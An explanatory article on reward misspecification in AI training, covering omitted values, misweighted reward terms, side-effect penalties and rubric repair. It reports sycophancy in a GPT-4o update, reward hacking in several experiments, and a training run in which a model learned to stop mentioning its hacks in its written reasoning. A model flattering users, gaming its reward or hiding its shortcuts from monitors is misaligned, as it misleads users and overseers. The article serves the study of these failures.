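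Someone with access to the training environments could test for an omission by finding tasks in which a model could succeed with or without harming an outsider, and checking whether success earned less when it involved harm. If it earned the same, the reward omitted the harm. If it earned slightly less and the model still chose the harmful approach because it was easier, the penalty was too small.

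## What happens when a language model's reward has the wrong weights?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI blamed a shift in the balance between its reward signals.

### The GPT-4o update

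During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

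A signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1, each new signal has a weight of 0.5, all of them vary equally from answer to answer, and the new signals are unrelated to the primary one. With one new signal, the primary signal accounts for 80% of the variation in total reward. With three, it accounts for 57% if the new signals are unrelated to one another, but only 31% if all three rise together for agreeable answers. Each addition could look harmless when tested separately, which fits OpenAI's remark that the changes had looked beneficial individually. The real figures are unknown because OpenAI has not published its weights and has named only one new signal.

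The ratings were also an imperfect measure, since people may like an answer that serves them badly later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. So the update used a flawed measure of what was good for users and gave it too much weight. Restoring the earlier version ended the problem, as the reweighting test requires if a weight was wrong. But the rollback also reversed the update's other changes, so it doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem.

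OpenAI tested the update before release. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably had the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

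### Length as a spurious term

People comparing two answers often prefer the longer one, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher. Length then has a positive weight, when the correct weight is zero because length has no value in itself. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained chat models with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that models usually get from training on human preferences.

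Length bias persists in recent reward models, though not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, and the unpadded correct ones 171. The oldest reward model picked the correct answer over the wrong one much more often when the correct one was padded, but padding made several newer models more likely to prefer the wrong answer. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have moved the weight on length, which should be zero, from positive to negative.

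In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between reward and length across five reward models. Its absolute value averaged 0.316, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

They also trained a small Llama model with an explicit penalty for each word fragment. Under the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 fragments to 170, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. Although the penalty was based only on length, it also affected accuracy and honesty about uncertainty.

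### Weights that nobody chose

In a rubric, the weight on a quality such as brevity depends partly on how many criteria mention it. If nine of ten equally weighted criteria require content and one requires brevity, brevity gets a tenth of the weight, even if the rubric's writer considers it as important as content.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) studied the effects of such imbalances by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 6,400 chat prompts, each with its own rubric. They sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. Total rubric reward kept rising during training, but the score for communication style stagnated. Criteria about conciseness made up 33.37% of that dimension's weight, and the model's score on them fell steadily. The average answer grew 38% longer over the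 last 200 of the 600 training steps.

The dimensions whose scores rose had much more weight than those whose scores stagnated or fell. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model had learned to list extra material, some of it irrelevant. Conciseness was therefore a misweighted value, because the rubrics included it but gave it too little weight to preserve it.

Xia and colleagues also report a decline in factual reliability, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the decline in conciseness, which appears in the unadjusted scores. The decline in reliability appears after they subtract the part of each score that other dimensions predict, and the remainder can fall even if the model isn't becoming less reliable.

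During training with these weights, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a separate chat benchmark, rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, then fell to an average of 67.4% over the last 200 steps. When Xia and colleagues gave every dimension equal influence, the average over those last steps was 72.5%. Adding a general preference score, which could reward qualities the rubrics left out, raised it to 78.1%. In this experiment, correcting the weights and rewarding the omitted qualities helped by similar amounts, about five and six points, although the preference score may also have corrected some of the rubric judge's mistakes.

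### When a tidy wrong answer outscores a correct one

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that adding rewards together can cause reward hacking even if each reward is valid. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with rewards for a correct answer, the required format and acceptable length. A weighted sum can give very different answers the same score, a problem they call *profile aliasing*. In the table, the second set of weights is 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 each for format and length.

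| Answer | Score with equal weights | Score with correctness weighted double |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format, acceptable length | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, right format, acceptable length | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct, wrong format, too long | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, right format, too long | 1 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, short, well-formatted answers earned two points out of three even when they were wrong, and the model soon learned to produce them. Between training steps 35 and 40, its average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Once nearly all the model's attempts are short and wrong, training has few correct answers to reinforce, so recovery is difficult. Yuan and colleagues call this stage *shortcut lock-in*.

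The standard training algorithm was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The researchers tested the results on three sets of problems and repeated the training with two other algorithms, PPO and GDPO.

| Training | Correct | Format score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, correctness weighted double | 45.9% | 97.2 | 97.1 |
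| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5% | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3% | 53.5 | 55.8 |

The weights themselves were poor, though Yuan and colleagues blame the fixed sum. Equal weights give a tidy wrong answer twice the reward of a correct but rambling one, which is presumably the wrong ranking for a mathematics model. Doubling the weight on correctness only makes the two rewards equal. Judging by the averages in the table, correctness would need almost six times the weight of each other term for the original model to outscore the one trained with equal weights.

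Still, wrong weights are only part of the explanation. A correct, tidy answer scores highest under both sets of weights, so this reward, like the one in *What Broke & Why*, passes the reweighting test even though training settled on something easier. The same equal weights also did much less damage under PPO. Under GRPO with a different starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%. When Yuan and colleagues trained chat models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together, equal weights raised all three.

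### More weight and a lower score

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) found a stranger result in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flow diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it follows the rules of the notation), readability and fidelity to a reference diagram. They compared equal weights with weights that gave one score 60% of the total weight. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned from example diagrams. The quality scores cover only valid diagrams.

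| Training reward | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Each model trained with extra weight on one quality scored lower on that quality than the model trained with equal weights. Under the reward that puts 60% of the weight on syntax, diagrams from the model trained on that reward average 0.68, while those from the equal-weights model average 0.86. Training had failed to find behaviour that the reward would have favoured, so this was not reward hacking.

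Rombach and colleagues suggest that the heavy weight made training rely on an unreliable signal, the small differences in syntax between similar diagrams. They also note that the three qualities belong to the same diagram, so optimizing for one can damage the structure that the others depend on.

But the evidence that the weights caused the collapse is weak. The researchers also ran two versions of the equal-weights reward that were mathematically identical but used separate code. Starting from the Llama model that had not seen example diagrams, one version reached a syntax score of 0.839 and the other 0.664, nearly the same score as in the collapse attributed to the weights. A collapse of this size can evidently happen without any change in the weights. Repeated runs with each set of weights would show whether the heavy weight makes a collapse more likely.

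The larger Qwen 2.5 14B had steadier scores. Putting 60% of the weight on syntax barely changed its syntax score (0.881, against 0.888 with equal weights), and putting 60% on fidelity slightly lowered its fidelity score. Readability rose whichever of the three scores was emphasized, probably because simple diagrams are easy to produce and score well on readability.

### Nominal and effective weight

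The *nominal* weight of a reward term is the number the designer writes in the formula. Its *effective* weight is how much the term influences what the model learns. The two can differ greatly, partly because of the arithmetic of GRPO.

For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Answers with a positive result become more likely. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out what happens when the reward is *R* + λ*S*, where *R* scores the task, *S* scores length and λ is the nominal weight on length. An answer's result is

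[(*R* − μ_R) + λ(*S* − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS)

Here μ is a group average, σ is a standard deviation, and σ_RS is the covariance of the two scores. The relative influence of the two scores therefore depends on how λ times the spread of *S* compares with the spread of *R*, not on λ alone.

Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and one point for an answer within a length limit. If 5% of a model's answers are correct and 50% are within the limit, the standard deviations are 0.22 for correctness and 0.50 for length, so length has more than twice the influence despite the equal nominal weights. If 98% of answers later meet the limit and 5% are still correct, the standard deviation for length falls to 0.14, and correctness has more influence even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

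In the extreme case, every answer in a group is wrong, so *R* is constant, λ cancels, and the result is (*S* − μ_S)/σ_S. A length weight of 0.01 then has the same effect as a weight of 1. At a 5% success rate, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Unlike in the relief camp, where a very small weight on water led to very little water, a very small weight on length can control most of the training.

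Dimensions with equal weights can therefore have quite unequal influence on the reward. In one comparison, Xia and colleagues averaged the raw scores of the rubric dimensions. The late win rate was 64.8%, below the 67.4% from the original unbalanced rubrics, because the dimensions with the most varied scores now dominated the average. The 72.5% came from rescaling every dimension to the same spread before averaging.

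Rescaling rewards doesn't correct for some being easier to earn than others. A model can meet a length limit by stopping early, but it can raise its accuracy only by getting better at mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Even with their own algorithm, which rescales each reward separately, a small model trained with equal weights reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped.

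They then lowered the weight on length for a larger model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. A designer who stopped at 0.5 might have concluded that the weight had no effect.

Adjusting the weights is therefore an unreliable way to control a model's behavior. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, doubling the weight on correctness raised accuracy, but not enough. A designer can't tell from the reward formula how a trained model will balance different qualities. If the model neglects one quality, the nominal weight on that quality was not necessarily too low. The quality may have varied too little, or been too hard to improve, for a reasonable weight to matter.

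### How serious were these failures, and could anyone undo them?

The GPT-4o update reached by far the most people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The model was easy to repair because OpenAI still had the old one, but the repair could not undo what people had already done on its advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger. OpenAI's accounts do not include an estimate of how many people were harmed.

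The failures in the 2026 experiments affected only research models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Some were severe by the researchers' measures, and the mathematics model lost a third of its accuracy. Correcting the reward weights partway through training might not have restored that accuracy, because by then the model produced few correct answers to learn from. Restarting from a copy saved before the collapse would be safer.

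Developers can step in earlier if they track each quality separately. Yuan and colleagues recorded accuracy throughout training, so they could see it fall within five steps even as total reward rose. Xia and colleagues had to regroup the rubric criteria before they could see conciseness declining. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and recognised the problem only after the model was public.

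## How can a missing value be found or protected?

Tracking each quality during training reveals a decline only in the qualities someone thought to track. A designer who suspects that the proxy omits something, but doesn't know what, can try to stop the agent from disturbing anything the proxy leaves out. Otherwise, the designer has to find the missing value and add it.

### Holding the omitted attributes constant

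Omitted attributes fall to their minimum values because the agent can lower them and spend the freed resources elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that can change only the attributes in its proxy, where the proxy is true utility with every omitted attribute fixed at its starting level. They show in Proposition 2 that the proxy then equals true utility in every outcome the agent can reach, so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

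Their recommender system, whose proxy includes only revenue and engagement, illustrates the effect.

| Starting levels (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | True utility at the start | After unrestricted optimisation | With diversity and well-being held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 16 | 14.1 | 20 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first system reaches the best possible total only because diversity and well-being happen to start at their ideal levels. In the other two systems, they start too low, and the restriction stops the program from raising them.

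Proposition 2 also requires the right weights on the attributes the proxy includes. Suppose all four levels start at 5, the best outcome, and the proxy counts a point of revenue as three points of engagement. Even with diversity and well-being held constant, the program lowers true utility from 20 to 18.9.

In practice, a designer cannot tell a program to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. But almost any useful action changes the world, so later methods have mostly penalised changes in what is possible afterwards.

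### Penalties for side effects

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability after doing nothing − reachability after the action)

The reachability of a state is γ^*n*, where *n* is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a number up to 1. A state the agent can no longer reach has a reachability of zero.

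Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. The robot can be on either side of the room and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. With γ = 1, breaking the vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Walking around the vase incurs no penalty, and the designer never had to mention vases. But the designer does have to choose a weight for the penalty, so the problem of omission has become one of weighting. If the detour reduces the robot's reward by 3 points, the robot will take it only if the weight is above 6.

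The penalty's effect also depends on what the world is compared with. If it is compared with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to someone who is about to eat it, and the agent can lower this penalty by interfering. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted creates a different problem. An agent that has earned its reward by saving a vase from the end of a belt can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing for a single step avoided both problems in their tests.

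*Attainable utility preservation*, developed by Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random:

penalty = average over auxiliary goals of |*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|

*Q* is the total reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then pursued the auxiliary goal. Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6 points on three such goals, and after breaking the vase it could earn 10, 2 and 6. The penalty before weighting is 2. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also penalises actions that make the agent better at its auxiliary goals, which discourages the agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need.

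Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well in small simulated worlds. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the approach in SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Agents with a single random auxiliary goal still completed their tasks while avoiding many side effects.

Both penalties protect what the agent can do afterwards, which may have little to do with what people value. A courier who frightens pedestrians can still reach every address in town. A language model that writes rambling answers loses no abilities, so neither method would have protected conciseness in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. The penalties can also protect things that don't matter. A robot that bakes a cake can't unbreak the eggs, and relative reachability penalizes that loss in the same way as the loss of a vase.

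A capable agent might also get around the penalty. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that it could build a second agent to do the damage while keeping its own abilities unchanged. The tests so far used worlds too simple to allow this.

### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study designers who inspect the results at regular intervals and can then replace the proxy or switch the program off. Without further assumptions, the best outcome they can guarantee is no change, which they get by switching the program off immediately. If they let it run, it might destroy most of the system's diversity for a negligible gain in revenue.

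Designers can choose which attributes to include in the proxy by their sensitivity, the gain in true utility per unit of resources, if the program is *efficient*. This means roughly that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise an included one. By Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small enough gain in the proxy also raises true utility, because the program moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

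In the recommender system, sensitivity is 1/(2 × level), so the most neglected attribute is the most sensitive. As the program raises an attribute, its sensitivity falls, and the designers have to update the proxy before another attribute becomes more sensitive. The program must therefore make changes slowly relative to how often the designers inspect it, and it must not interfere with their updates.

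The guarantee can also stop applying while improvement is still possible. Suppose the proxy can include two attributes and the attribute levels are 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 6.3. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no choice of two satisfies the theorem, and progress stops at 19.8 although 20 is possible.

Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by combining updates with protection. In each round, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the program holds all the others constant. True utility then converges to its maximum. In the table, the system starts badly unbalanced, and the program finishes optimising in each round.

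| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue, engagement | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 18.8 |
| 2 | Revenue, diversity | 5 | 6.4 | 5 | 3 | 19.4 |
| 3 | Engagement, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every proxy in the table omits two of the four values. If the designers had kept any one proxy and let the program change everything, true utility would have ended at 14.1.

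Neth objects that this method requires designers to measure what they were assumed to be unable to measure. They need a measure of well-being to put it in the proxy in round 3 and to hold it constant before then. They also need to know every attribute's sensitivity, which depends on true utility. Neth asks why designers who could measure all this would use a proxy at all.

The objection is strong, though designers don't need full measurement. Theorem 3 requires them to know which attributes currently matter most, not by how much. The operators of a recommender system may recognize that well-being has become the most pressing problem long before they can quantify it. But they still have to include some measure of well-being in the next proxy, and that measure can be gamed.

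Neth suggests a weaker rule that assumes only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the start. The rule also requires a decline gradual enough to notice in time, unlike the sudden drops in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

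### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the idea that designers choose a reward because it works in the situations they have in mind. The agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by optimising the stated reward in the designer's test environment)

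A larger β means that the agent assumes a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the grocery shop buys a delivery robot whose designer tested it in a town without tram tracks. The stated reward is −1 for each minute of travel. This reward would have produced the same behaviour in the test town whatever the owner thinks about crossing tram tracks, so it carries no information about the owner's view. Suppose also that the robot considers it equally likely that crossing the tracks is worth −5, 0 or +5, and that a shortcut across them saves 2 minutes.

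| Way of choosing | Value of the shortcut | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the stated reward literally | +2 | Crosses |
| Averages over the possible rewards | +2 | Crosses |
| Assumes the worst of the possible rewards | −3 | Stays on the road |

Planning for the worst case can protect a missing value. Uncertainty alone does not, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning with a simulated robot that had to cross terrain containing lava, which the designer had not considered. Robots that planned cautiously avoided the lava far more often than robots that followed the stated reward literally.

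This caution also makes the robot avoid a harmless cycle path if its designer never tested one. The method depends on the designer noticing any problems in the test environment. If the test town had tram tracks and the designer overlooked the danger, the robot would take the missing penalty as evidence that crossing them is fine. The robot can also be uncertain about tram tracks only if its model of the world distinguishes them from other road surfaces.

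### Learning a feature from corrections

When an agent's model lacks the relevant feature, people's corrections can reveal that it is missing. In the robot experiments by Andreea Bobu and colleagues described earlier, the sign of a missing feature was a correction that none of the known features explained well. A robot that assumes its list of features is complete will still change some weight after such a correction. For example, if a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop and its model includes only height and the tilt of its cup, it may learn to carry the cup lower. Bobu and colleagues' robot instead learned less from corrections its known features couldn't explain.

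In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and colleagues had people directly teach a robot a feature missing from its reward. A person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, and repeats this from several starting points. If the feature is closeness to a laptop, for example, the person might start with the arm right above the laptop and move it away. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each path. The robot adds this quantity to its reward and uses further corrections to set the quantity's weight. In tests on a robot arm, the resulting rewards worked better in new situations than rewards that a network had learned from complete demonstrations.

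The method needs a person who notices the problem and can demonstrate the missing feature. A person could realistically demonstrate distance from a laptop, but it's hard to imagine demonstrating community well-being by moving an arm. A poor fit can also have a cause other than a missing feature, such as a clumsy push.

### Searching for gaps before training

For language models, developers can look for omissions in a rubric without waiting for a trained model to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models attack and repair a rubric before training begins:

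1. An attacking model writes an answer that is meant to earn full marks despite a serious flaw.
2. A second model grades the answer against the rubric. If it earns full marks, a judge checks that the flaw is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria have survived.

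The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repaired rubric adds a check for that error. In another, the rubric asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct one contains. The search finds both omitted values, as in the first example, and mismeasured values, as in the second.

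Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. One answer in each pair was known to be better. A rubric earned full credit for a pair if it scored the better answer higher, and half credit for a tie.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written once from the question | 70.1% |
| Repaired after a model described possible flaws, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
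| Repaired using answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
| Best earlier method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise the rubric helped little. Most of the improvement required an answer that passed the rubric but was demonstrably bad. The rubrics also hardly grew (on one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria.

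The researchers then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 real user questions. The table shows the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Best earlier method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

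Across all the benchmarks, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Their advantage over unrepaired rubrics was large for the weakest model and under one point for the strongest. Even the unrepaired rubrics improved all three models on this benchmark, so their gaps reduced the improvement but didn't make the models worse than before. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics did much more damage, at least according to their judges.

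Yang and colleagues did not measure directly how often the trained models exploited their rubrics, and they describe the length-adjusted results as indirect evidence. The search is also limited because the same language model served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer in the main experiments, so a flaw it can't detect will never lead to a repair. The method can therefore find values missing from the rubric only if the model has already learned them.

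Fixing an omission can also create a wrong weight, because these rubrics weight every criterion equally. If the fixed rubric for the French capital had one criterion for the city and one for the continent, an answer that named Lyon and placed it in Europe would score as well as one that named Paris and placed it in Asia.

### When a new term hides the problem

A designer who has found a missing value still needs a way to measure it. If the agent can improve its score on that measure by concealing what it does, the new term may only hide the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way can gain by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

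*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements showing that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less.

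If those features roughly track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the telltale words.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, because hacking may have increased in the comparison run too.

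Like the shop's bonus for months without a reported accident, judging a model by its written reasoning lets the agent do better by hiding what it did. Judging it this way also makes the next omission harder to find, because a model's reasoning is one of the few places where developers can see that it has detected something a test doesn't check for.

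## How can wrong weights be found and corrected?

Each value that has a term in the reward also needs a weight, which the designer has to choose. The easiest way to check the weights is to calculate the exchange rates they imply and ask whether the designer would accept them. This doesn't require training a model.

### The exchange rates in a reward

Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions and scores each answer like this:

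reward = 5 × correct + 2 × politeness − 0.1 × seconds

"Correct" is 1 or 0, politeness is a rating from 0 to 5, and the last term counts the seconds a customer waits. Dividing one weight by another gives the exchange rate between two terms. A correct answer is worth 50 seconds of waiting and a point of politeness is worth 20, so a correct answer is worth only 2.5 points of politeness.

The company would probably reject the first of these rates. If a wrong answer forces the customer to spend another ten minutes getting the right one, correctness should be worth at least 600 seconds, which requires a weight of 60 instead of 5.

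| Answer | Original reward | Reward with correctness weighted 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, politeness 3, 90 seconds | 2 | 57 |
| Wrong, politeness 5, 10 seconds | 9 | 9 |

The designer can also check how much risk the reward allows, as Knox and colleagues did for driving. Suppose the assistant can answer in 10 seconds or pass the question to a human, who always gets it right but takes 240 seconds. Politeness is 3 either way. Under the original reward, even a wrong quick answer scores 5, while the human's correct answer scores −13, so the assistant should never ask for help. With a weight of 60 on correctness, it should guess whenever it is more than 62% sure. If the company wants it to guess only when it is at least 95% sure, the weight has to be 460.

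The two questions led to very different weights. At 0.1 points per second, 460 points equals about 77 minutes of waiting. So either a wrong answer does much more harm than a ten-minute delay, or the company is asking for too much caution. The company has to decide which is true before it can set the weight.

*Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) asks people for the probability at which they are indifferent, and also how much of one attribute would make up for a given amount of another. Once the ratio of two weights is known, an analyst can merge the two attributes into one and repeat the process. Three attributes need only two ratios, so asking for the third tests whether the answers are consistent. Knox and colleagues propose expressing driving rewards in money, which would turn every weight into a price that people can compare with real costs.

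Acceptable exchange rates don't guarantee acceptable behaviour, because a term's effective weight in training can differ from its nominal one.

### Learning weights from comparisons

People find it hard to state weights directly. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) gives the example "I like this film 0.4 much". Choosing between two films is easier, and people's choices are typically more consistent over time than their scores.

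Choices can still reveal a weight. If the company prefers a correct answer to a wrong one that arrives 300 seconds sooner, but prefers the wrong one when it arrives 900 seconds sooner, then correctness is worth between 300 and 900 seconds. The next choice should test 600 seconds, the midpoint, and each choice made this way halves the remaining range.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, extend this to any number of objectives. They assume that a user has a hidden weight for each objective and can compare two policies unless the difference is too small to notice. Their algorithm works in three steps:

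1. It finds policies whose average results on the objectives are linearly independent, so that no policy's results are a weighted combination of the others'.
2. It uses the user's comparisons to estimate how valuable each policy is relative to a benchmark policy.
3. Each of these ratios gives one equation, and solving the equations together gives the weights, up to a common scale.

The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

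Because policies can have uncertain results, the user may have to compare sets of possible outcomes. For example, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive is faster on average, at 54 minutes. A traveller with a plane to catch may still prefer the subway, and no weight on average travel time can represent that preference.

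### Comparisons that leave a weight undetermined

With weighted sums, a person prefers answer A to answer B when

*w*₁ × (A's lead on the first value) + *w*₂ × (A's lead on the second value) > 0

If A is ahead on both values, this holds for every pair of positive weights, so the choice carries no information about their ratio.

| How A differs from B | What choosing A reveals |
|---|---|
| Correct instead of wrong, and 60 seconds faster | Nothing about the exchange rate |
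| As correct as B, and 60 seconds faster | Only that speed has some value |
| Correct instead of wrong, but 60 seconds slower | Correctness is worth more than 60 seconds |

Collecting more comparisons in which two objectives favour the same answer does not reduce uncertainty about the ratio of their weights. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two objectives favour different answers in HelpSteer, a set of language-model answers that people rated on several qualities. Among pairs with no tie on either quality, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in 2.7%, while helpfulness and concision did so in 77.4%. If people gave only an overall preference for each pair, about 27 in every thousand preferences would help estimate the weight of correctness relative to helpfulness.

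A low rate of conflict between objectives might also mean that the ratio of their weights hardly matters, but the rate is a poor guide to answers unlike those in the dataset, which optimisation may well produce. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on helpfulness and correctness, both scores improved at every weight they tried. By contrast, in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated, helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction following on only 16–19% of pairs, yet every trained model scored worse than the starting model on the objective paired with helpfulness. These models wrote long, repetitive answers, and both scores rose when the researchers limited repetition.

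Some values cannot be detected by comparing single cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who want a decision rule to treat groups equally or to spread harm in proportion. What such a value requires in one case depends on what the rule does in others. Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly interdependent of these values cannot be detected from case-by-case choices, even by a learner that knows they might exist. The company might want its assistant to be equally accurate for customers who write in their second language, but no choice between two answers to one question would show this. A method that estimates weights from such choices can therefore omit a value.

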